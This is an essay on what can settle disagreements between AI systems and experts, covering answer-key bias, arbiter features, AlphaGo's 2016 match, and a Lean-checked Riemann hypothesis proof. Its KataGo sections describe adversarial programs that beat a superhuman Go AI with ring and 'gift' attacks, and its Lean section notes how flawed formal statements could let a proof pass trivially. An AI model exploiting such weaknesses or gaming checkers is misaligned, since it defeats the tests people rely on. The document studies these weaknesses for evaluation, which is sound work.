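# Kinds of ground truth that settle disputes between AI systems and experts

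## What can settle a disagreement between an AI system and experts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer many questions that people used to take only to experts, such as what a scan shows, where a hurricane will come ashore, or whether a proof is valid. When a system and the experts give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, and deciding which requires something other than their own opinions. A game ends with a score, a proof-checking program accepts or rejects a proof, and instruments record where a hurricane went, but nobody has yet found an equivalent in ethics.

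The most common way of testing an AI system cannot settle its disagreements with experts. Researchers ask experts a set of questions and grade the system against their answers. The system loses a point wherever it disagrees, even if it is right and the experts are wrong. A perfect score would only mean that it matched the experts' answers, mistakes included, so no score on such a test can by itself show that the system answers better than they do.

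### The answer-key problem

If experts answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system might answer 97 correctly. The experts' answers are used as the answer key. How often the AI agrees with them depends on how many of its three errors are on questions the experts also got wrong.

| Errors the AI shares with the experts | AI's score on the experts' key | Disputed questions | AI right in the dispute | Experts right in the dispute |
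|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | 89 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 91 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 93 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The AI scores between 87 and 93, and its score rises only if it shares the experts' mistakes. An AI with no errors would score 90, less than the 93 in the bottom row. A much worse system that repeats all ten of the experts' errors and adds two of its own would score 98, despite being right on only 88 questions.

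Regulators of medical tests have long known this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which covers manufacturers who compare a new test with an older method that may itself be wrong. Both a better test and a bad one will agree poorly with the older method. The FDA sees "no statistical solution" to telling these apart, and asks manufacturers in that position to report agreement and not to call it accuracy.

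Statistics can partly settle a disagreement, given some assumptions. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) starts from items that several people have each classified. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability p, and that one being right makes the other no less likely to be right. Then both are right, and therefore agree, at least p² of the time. This puts a ceiling on their accuracy: annotators who agree on 81 percent of items are right on at most 90 percent. The model's rate of agreement with the answer key is a floor on its accuracy if, on items where the key is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model whose floor is above the annotators' ceiling is more accurate than the average annotator. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the ceiling was 90.4 percent and the best model's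 floor was 91.9 percent.

The weak point is the assumption about the model, which may well fail if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes from their answers. Xu and his co-authors could check their assumptions only on toy tasks with known answers, such as identifying the most common colour in a picture, and they advise others to collect some true answers as well. Their result is also about averages, so it doesn't settle who is right on any individual item.

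Expert answer keys can be far less accurate than the 90 percent in the example. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on the specialists' own subjects. The researchers already knew the answers to a quarter of the claims, in four cases out of five because they had inserted an error themselves. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of these planted claims correctly. AI agents then challenged the specialists' verdicts with evidence, and the specialists ruled on each challenge. After four rounds, their accuracy on the planted claims had reached 90.9 percent. This improvement is believable because it was measured on claims with known answers. The revised key could not have shown it, because the AI's arguments had influenced the key and would tend to bias it in the AI's favour.

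### Ground truth, arbiters and labels

Ground truth is the answer used to score competing judgments, obtained without relying on those judgments. The arbiter is the procedure or event that provides this answer, such as a final score or a measured storm position. A label is a human judge's answer that developers use to train or score an AI system. In the *DeepFact* study, the planted errors were ground truth and the specialists' verdicts were labels.

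AI developers often use the term "ground truth" for two different things. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) distinguishes the ordinary meaning, information known to be true on objective evidence, from the meaning in AI, the data used to teach the algorithm. Confusing the two causes practical problems. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a US hospital that tried out five diagnostic tools that had scored highly against experts' labels, and none met expectations.

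Medicine uses the term "reference standard" for the best available test in a field, which serves as ground truth although it can be wrong. The FDA acknowledges that which test counts as the best depends on opinion and practice within the profession. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that current reporting guidance prefers "reference standard" to "ground truth" wherever labels are uncertain.

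### Seven features of an arbiter

Some arbiters are much better than others, and seven features account for most of the difference.

An arbiter is independent if its verdict does not depend on the judgment of either party. If two travellers disagree about whether a suitcase is too heavy, the airline's scale is a better arbiter than a friend who has just listened to one of them. AI models used to judge AI output often lack this independence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three AI models and a group of human experts assessed the same comments on scientific papers. On whether a comment was significant, the models agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with the humans only at 0.43 to 0.55. The researchers had no direct evidence on whether the models' shared standard was closer to the truth or further from it. Counting disagreements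 cannot supply that evidence, so *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) built a reference from the judgments of people who had not seen any of the automated verdicts.

Advance agreement means that both sides accept what will decide the question before they know the result. Otherwise the loser may redefine the question afterwards, for example by claiming that the "bigger" of two pumpkins is the wider one, not the heavier one. The FDA wants any newly constructed reference standard to exist, ideally, before anyone collects a specimen. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) likewise reserves accuracy terms for references that researchers fixed in advance and independently of the system being tested.

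Determinacy means that each question has one definite verdict. A thermometer can settle whether it is freezing outside, but nothing can settle whether it is chilly. Requiring a yes or no answer for unclear cases can change a study's result. In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, radiologists found 23 of 50 knee X-rays indeterminate, and the apparent benefit of an AI assistant came mostly from those. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that when the answer key is very uncertain, a weak system can look as good as an expert, or better than a stronger system.

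Delay is the time it takes for the ground truth to become available. A diet such as "bison and broccoli", the example in Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, takes a minute to invent, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

Noise is chance variation that can let the worse judge win a single comparison. In the top row of the table, the experts are the worse judge but win 3 of the 13 disputes, so anyone who looked at one dispute picked at random would have nearly a one-in-four chance of backing the wrong side. Even all 13 disputes are not quite enough to rule out chance. If each dispute were a coin toss between equally good judges, a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 3 would still occur about 9 percent of the time.

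Coverage is the share of disputed questions that the arbiter can answer. A textbook that prints answers only to the odd-numbered exercises has a coverage of one half. An arbiter can show which side is more accurate without covering the questions on which both sides agree. In every row of the table, the AI wins seven more disputes than the experts, which matches the true gap between 97 and 90 correct answers. But the disputes alone do not show how accurate either side is. If the AI and the experts shared 40 more mistakes, they would be right on only 57 and 50 questions but would still produce the same 13 disputes as in the top row. For this reason, the FDA asks manufacturers who want to estimate accuracy to check some of the agreed cases too.

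Question mismatch, the last of these, is a difference between the question people dispute and the question the arbiter answers. For example, parents may want to know whether their daughter drives safely, but her driving test shows only that she can do so for half an hour beside an examiner.

Wei's essay lists similar properties of a task: people agree on what a good solution is, answers can be checked quickly, many can be checked at once, the checks have little noise, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Wei argues that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how far the task has these properties. If that is right, AI will tend to be strongest where the ground truth for settling disputes is best, and the fields in which it has demonstrably beaten experts will overstate its abilities in general.

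### How an outsider can judge rival experts

Most people who face a disagreement between an AI and an expert can neither assess the question themselves nor wait for an arbiter. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) analysed this predicament for an outsider who hears two human experts contradict each other. He finds five kinds of evidence the outsider might use to choose between them: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence by others (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

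Outsiders can rarely check the premises of each side's arguments, so the arguments are of limited help to them. They may notice that one side rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence that the first side has greater expertise. But he warns against judging by quickness and smoothness, which a practised debater can produce without superior knowledge. This warning matters more with language models because they answer quickly and smoothly on nearly any topic.

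The number of people who share a belief can also be misleading. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. By Bayes' rule, the weight of one expert's belief is the chance that he would hold it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would hold it if it were false. A second believer multiplies this weight by the chance that he agrees with the first if the belief is true, divided by the chance that he agrees if it is false. For a blind follower both chances are 1, so his agreement adds nothing. The same holds for someone who follows the guru 80 percent of the time, whether or not the belief is true. A model trained to reproduce experts' labels may come close to being such a follower, and its agreement with the experts is weak confirmation of their view.

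Interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports with non-profit sponsors, compared with 5 percent of those that drug companies paid for. Such a difference is a reason to be cautious about one side, but it cannot show that the other side is right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the outsider's best evidence, but using them seems circular, because someone who cannot judge answers in a field would appear unable to judge which past answers were right. He responds by distinguishing esoteric claims, which only specialists can assess, from exoteric claims, which anyone can. The same claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could assess the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that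 day, anyone there will be able to check it by looking up. That observation will have almost every virtue on the list above, but it will come 130 years after the prediction. Repairs can be checked in the same way much sooner, since a customer who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether the room has become cool. When there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, repeated success is hard to attribute to luck.

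Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for others, so a few verified records can support trust in many people. But Goldman concedes that outsiders only occasionally have the records they need. A juror who hears two expert witnesses, for example, cannot look up how often each has been right.

### From a track record to an unchecked question

When an arbiter settles one dispute, it shows who was right on that question but little about who is the better judge, because the worse judge may have been lucky. A track record is a judge's scored results on many questions with known answers. People use it to infer who is likely to be right when the answer is unknown, but that inference can fail in several ways.

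The number of checked questions is the easiest part to deal with. If someone draws 100 questions at random from a large stock and the AI gets 97 right, its success rate over the whole stock is probably between about 92 and 99 percent. This estimate depends on the draw being random. In practice, people check the questions that are easy to check, which may also be the ones that are easy to answer. The FDA calls the medical version of this problem spectrum bias. A study that includes very healthy and very sick patients but leaves out those in between makes a test look better than it will be in use.

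The AI system must also stay the same, because one version's track record is only indirect evidence about the next version. The guidance recommends studying the final version of a device under its final instructions, which is hard to do with AI models that companies replace every few months.

Even a single version of an AI system may be less reliable than its record suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made up of elementary tasks, gives reason to doubt that an AI system that can solve hard problems will also get simple ones right, as people assume a human expert will. The top models solved 99.3 to 100 percent of the task families in at least one of their tries, but no model solved more than 92.4 percent of them reliably. When a model failed a family, it had usually failed only one of the several prompts in that family. So a system's record on one set of questions may not hold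 even when the same questions are reworded.

The hardest condition to check is whether the unchecked question requires the same ability as the questions in the track record. A good record at forecasting elections is some evidence that a forecaster will be right about next year's election, but much weaker evidence that the forecaster is right about whether a voting system is fair. Nobody can test how much weaker, because ethics has no independent check.

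## Games: what AlphaGo's wins over Lee Sedol did and did not decide

In board games, the rules provide an independent check. Go is an East Asian game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Before 2015, the best programs played no better than strong amateurs. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016, it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles.

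Many experts doubted that AlphaGo was ready. Lee predicted he would win by a landslide. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without experience, also expected Lee to win, and Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave the two equal chances. Go experts had found errors in AlphaGo's games against Fan, and outsiders could not know how much the program had improved in the five months since. AlphaGo then won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. The milestone had come "a decade earlier than many predicted", according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016).

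In game two, AlphaGo's move 37 placed a stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board, and one of the English-language commentators took it for a mistake. DeepMind later put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000 (statement reprinted by History of Information). AlphaGo won the game, and Conn (2016) reported the same day, in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, that AlphaGo's suspected errors had turned out to give it an advantage. People have repeated that account ever since, but the win does not establish that those moves helped AlphaGo.

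### How the rules fix a result

The match used Chinese rules, under which each player scores one point at the end of the game for every stone they have on the board and one for every empty point their stones surround. White also gets 7.5 points as compensation for moving second, and the half point prevents ties. The board has 361 points, so if Black ends with 184 and White with 177, the compensation brings White's score to 184.5 and White wins by half a point.

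Before counting, the players remove stones that could not escape capture. If they disagree about which stones those are, they can play on to find out. Both sides accept these rules before the first move, and the count does not depend on anyone's opinion of how well either side played. Few other ways to settle a dispute are as independent, as definite and as fully agreed in advance, though the rules of formal logic, which fix whether a proof is valid, come close.

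All five games in Seoul ended in resignation, so none was counted. A resignation is a loss under the rules, which makes the outcome just as definite, but it depends on the loser's own assessment of the position. This only slightly weakens the result's independence, because a player who resigns gives up any remaining chance of winning and has good reason not to do so too early.

### Why a win does not vindicate a move

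The result of a Go game shows who played better overall in that game, but not whether a particular move was good. Game two lasted 211 moves, 106 by AlphaGo and 105 by Lee. The outcome depended on all of them, so AlphaGo's win doesn't show whether move 37 helped or hurt its chances.

Lee's win in game four raises the same difficulty. By DeepMind's figures, his move 78 was as improbable as AlphaGo's move 37. But according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, tweeted that the program had made a mistake on move 79. If AlphaGo had a better reply available, Lee won partly because of that mistake.

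In principle, there is a right answer about any move in Go. The game has no luck or hidden information, and if the rules also forbid endless repetition, one side can always force a win by playing perfectly. A move is a mistake if it turns a won position into a lost one. But each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10^172 arrangements, and nobody can work out perfect play on a full-sized board. This standard can therefore settle almost no disputes about single moves, except near the end of a game.

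Here too, the experts are answering a different question. By the strict definition, a player whose position is already lost cannot make a mistake, but commentators who call a move bad usually mean that it lowers the player's chances against a real opponent.

An experiment could test that directly. Strong players would play many games from the position after move 37 and many from the position after the move the commentators preferred. If the true win rates were 52 and 50 percent, it would take about 5,000 games from each position for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. The result would apply only to players like those who took part.

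### What an engine's estimate adds

Strong Go programs offer a rough substitute for this experiment. KataGo, a free program that many professionals use to analyse their games, contains a neural network that has learned, by playing against itself, to estimate each side's chance of winning from any position. An estimate of 60 percent for Black means roughly that Black would win six games in ten if KataGo played both sides. Analysts can then grade a move by how far it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning.

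This gives a verdict on every move, which the result of a game cannot do. It also corrects for human commentators' tendency to judge a move by the points it gains. AlphaGo chose moves by its estimated chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a move with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. Late in game two, commentators called one of its moves a blatant mistake, perhaps because the move gave up points that AlphaGo did not need.

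But the estimate is itself a judgment by a program that plays the game, so using it to settle a dispute between a program and a professional is like asking one of the parties to decide. Hassabis said that AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances was around 70 percent at move 79 of game four and "dived" at move 87. A single loss cannot show that the 70 percent was wrong, since a player with a 70 percent chance should lose three games in ten. His verdict that move 79 was a mistake seems to rest on AlphaGo's later estimates, which would mean using one estimate to correct another. Consistency tests, which researchers have run on a chess engine, can expose some errors of this kind but cannot establish the right estimate.

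### How much five games can show

The 4–1 score is weak evidence even about who is the better player. If AlphaGo and Lee were equally strong, each game would be a coin toss, and five games could go in 32 equally likely ways. AlphaGo wins all five games in one of these and exactly four in five others, so its chance of scoring 4–1 or better would be 6/32, or 18.75 percent. Scientists usually want a figure below 5 percent before they rule out chance.

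The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, and there are no draws, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Inverting the formula gives the rating gap for a win rate p as 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). AlphaGo won 80 percent of its games against Lee, so p/(1 − p) is 4. The logarithm of 4 is about 0.602, which makes the gap about 241 points. But this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five games. At the usual 95 percent level, a score of 4–1 is compatible with any true win rate from about 28 percent to more than 99 percent. In Elo terms, AlphaGo could have been anywhere from about 160 points weaker than Lee to about 900 points stronger.

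Later games removed the doubt about the program's successor, AlphaGo Master. Between December 29, 2016 and January 4, 2017, it won 60 online games in a row against professionals. Between equal players, the probability of such a run is 2^−60, or about one in a billion billion. Even a player with a 95 percent chance of winning each game would have less than a 5 percent chance of winning all 60. In May 2017, Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, winning the first game by only half a point. These games provide little evidence about the program that had played Lee, since DeepMind described Master as three stones stronger, where a stone is the unit Go players use to measure head starts.

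In games of chance, noise is a much larger problem. Suppose a poker player gains an average of 0.05 betting units per hand against a weaker opponent, with a standard deviation of 10 units per hand. After n hands, the standard error of the average is 10/√n, and it takes 160,000 hands to reduce this to half the player's edge. Organisers can lower the number by dealing every hand twice, with the players' cards swapped the second time, so that both get the same luck. If this cut the standard deviation to a third, about 18,000 hands would be enough. Go doesn't need this correction, because nothing in the game is random except the choice of who plays Black.

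### Programs that beat KataGo without playing Go well

More games reduce the noise, but they cannot show how a program would do against a kind of opponent it has never played. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such an opponent for KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's internal workings.

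The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by what most people would call a technicality. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Two human players would have removed the stray stones as dead and given KataGo the win. But the researchers used a rule set for computer Go that counts every stone left on the board, so KataGo could not claim that territory. KataGo had trained under this rule set, so the loss was fair, but it shows that the winner can depend on which rules the two sides have agreed to.

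The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's strength depends on how far it searches before each move, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

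The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. But the ring attack is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

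These games also provide evidence about the accuracy of win-probability estimates, which a single loss by AlphaGo could not provide. Against the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. If those estimates had been right, it would have lost about one game in a hundred.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of its games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which a defender and an adversary took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program built on a transformer, in case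 the flaw came from the different type of neural network that KataGo used. The original adversary won few or no games against the defended programs, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
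| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Defender after nine rounds, final adversary | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
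| Defender after nine rounds, new adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the 65 percent win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27 percent when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. But finding a new weakness still took much less computing than training the program. The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions, took 6 percent of the computing used to train its target.

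KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, traced the problem to how the program learns. It improves by playing against itself, and ring-shaped groups seldom arise in those games. These groups also take a vast number of forms, and what KataGo learns about ordinary groups does not carry over to them well enough.

In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first version that can run transformer networks, which are stronger than all its earlier networks. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them yet, but the 78 percent in the last row of the table is a reason to doubt that switching to transformers will be enough to protect KataGo.

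### Strength depends on the opponent

No set of Elo ratings can fit the results among KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs, because they form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Elo sums up each player in one number and assumes that odds multiply: if A beats B four times out of five and B beats C equally often, A should beat C with odds of 16 to 1. The adversary wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo, which would make it about 620 points stronger than KataGo and far stronger than any human, but amateurs beat it.

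AlphaGo's win showed how it performed against an excellent professional who was trying to play good Go. Nobody has published a test of the 2016 program against the ring attack, but people have used it to beat several other Go programs. Wang and colleagues describe a separate project in which an adversary won 65 percent of its games against a replica of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. A track record should come from randomly drawn questions, but in a game the opponent helps choose them. A record from ordinary games covers the positions that ordinary play produces, and an adversary avoids those.

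Ten years after the match in Seoul, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but the researcher who used the ring attack had done so repeatedly years earlier, without a head start. Shin began each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly, then won the other two by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. The score is even weaker evidence than AlphaGo's 4–1, since a player exactly as good as the opponent will win at least two of three games half the time.

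Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that Shin started the deciding game with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. He had lost the first game with the same two-stone handicap, and KataGo had an overwhelming record against other professionals who received it. The estimate may well be correct when KataGo plays both sides, but it was far too high for a human playing against KataGo.

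## Machine-checked proof: the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A valid proof covers every case, whereas a Go program's record of wins is weak evidence of how it would do against new opponents. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians accepted the proof before anyone had read all of it. Programs had checked its steps, and people had checked that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

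### What the hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function in a standard way to all complex numbers except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it corresponds to a point on a plane. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

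The zeros matter because they determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on this error, roughly the square root of the size. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error there is less than about 1.1 million.

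By 2004, computers had confirmed the hypothesis for the first ten trillion nontrivial zeros. Only a proof could settle it, although this much evidence would be enough in most fields. A mathematical pattern can hold for trillions of cases and still fail. For example, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a given number is too high for every number anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often.

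### A proof without a paper

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and wrote a four-page note instead of a paper. In the note, he says that he had the idea of combining two methods that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A written version of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it inappropriate to post something so unreadable.

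Experts could understand little of the note's outline. One wrote to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, so experts who had only the note would have had good reason to dismiss it.

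Instead, people who develop and use Lean spent a day checking the code. On November 21, they published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

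### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. A formal proof includes every step, even those an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, so a computer can check each one against the rules of logic.

In Lean, every statement describes a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that kind. For example, if a whole number n is even, then n² is even too. The proof of this statement is a procedure that turns evidence that n is even into evidence that n² is even. The evidence that n is even is a whole number k for which n = 2k. From k, the procedure produces 2k², which is the evidence that n² is even because n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k². Checking the proof is a mechanical task, even if the procedure was hard to find, because it only requires confirming that the procedure takes the right kind of input and always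 gives the right kind of output.

People and AI models don't write out long proofs in this form themselves. They write shorter instructions, which one part of Lean expands into the full object. The kernel, a small separate program, then checks the finished object from scratch, so a mistake in the expansion does no harm as long as the kernel works. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the kernel as the trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built.

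Every proof also needs axioms, which are statements it uses without proving them. Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any collection that is not empty. The third applies to definitions that group related objects, and makes the objects in a group equal. Mathematicians on both sides of a dispute nearly always accept these axioms, while people in moral disputes may lack such shared assumptions. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in place of its proof, but Lean then includes the gap in its list of the theorem's assumptions, which anyone can print.

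A proof checker settles disputes at least as well as the rules of Go do. Its result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible the argument looks, and the result has no noise, so one accepted proof is enough. A rejection settles less, because the theorem may still be true even though this attempt to prove it failed.

The main weakness of machine-checked proof used to be that it covered few theorems, since people had to turn written proofs into code by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

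### Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis?

Saying that a proof has been "checked in Lean" can mean several things. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to interpret the claim in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He listed four questions to ask about any such code, especially if AI wrote it. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) summarises them as whether the formal statement means the same as the ordinary one, whether a computer can compile the code, whether the code really proves that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The joint statement of November 21 answers the same four questions. The people who certified the proof therefore used criteria that Buzzard had published before he knew what they would be applied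 to, which is close to agreeing on the criteria in advance.

Only people can answer the first question. Buzzard illustrates this with a plausible attempt to state Fermat's last theorem in Lean:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, since a statement needn't be true to be meaningful, but nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof under the name of Fermat's last theorem.

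For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib. In ordinary notation it is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains the purpose of each condition. Without the second, the trivial zero at −2 would be a counterexample. The third excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's version is about −0.977 there, partly because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The first formal statement that the mathematician David Loeffler announced did not exclude s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Since the value isn't 0, adding the condition made no logical difference,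 but only a person who knows what the hypothesis is supposed to mean can look for this kind of error.

Loeffler and Michael Stoll described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to what they were able to prove. According to the joint statement, experts in Lean and in number theory had also vetted the formal statement carefully.

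Alpöge's code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that govern how primes are distributed among remainders, such as 1 and 3 after division by 4. The formal statements for this result came with the release and had not had the same scrutiny. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the joint statement certified only the original hypothesis. All the statements together take up only about twenty lines, although a reader also has to rely on Mathlib's definitions of the functions they mention.

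Other theorem statements are much harder to check. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, because a mistake in one group's definition would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. But some mistakes would make a theorem easier to prove, so the existence of a proof is a much weaker guarantee that the statement is right than a person's careful reading.

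Sometimes the code is not meant to state the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result. The danger is that readers will assume a paper's Lean code covers its main claim.

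### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Buzzard's second question can be hard to answer because large proofs can overwhelm ordinary computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

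Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a table of checks on the Riemann proof the day the proof was released. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules, the files that make up the proof, compiled without an error. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, but it only started the programs that produced the results. Anyone with a large enough computer could run the same programs without it. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.

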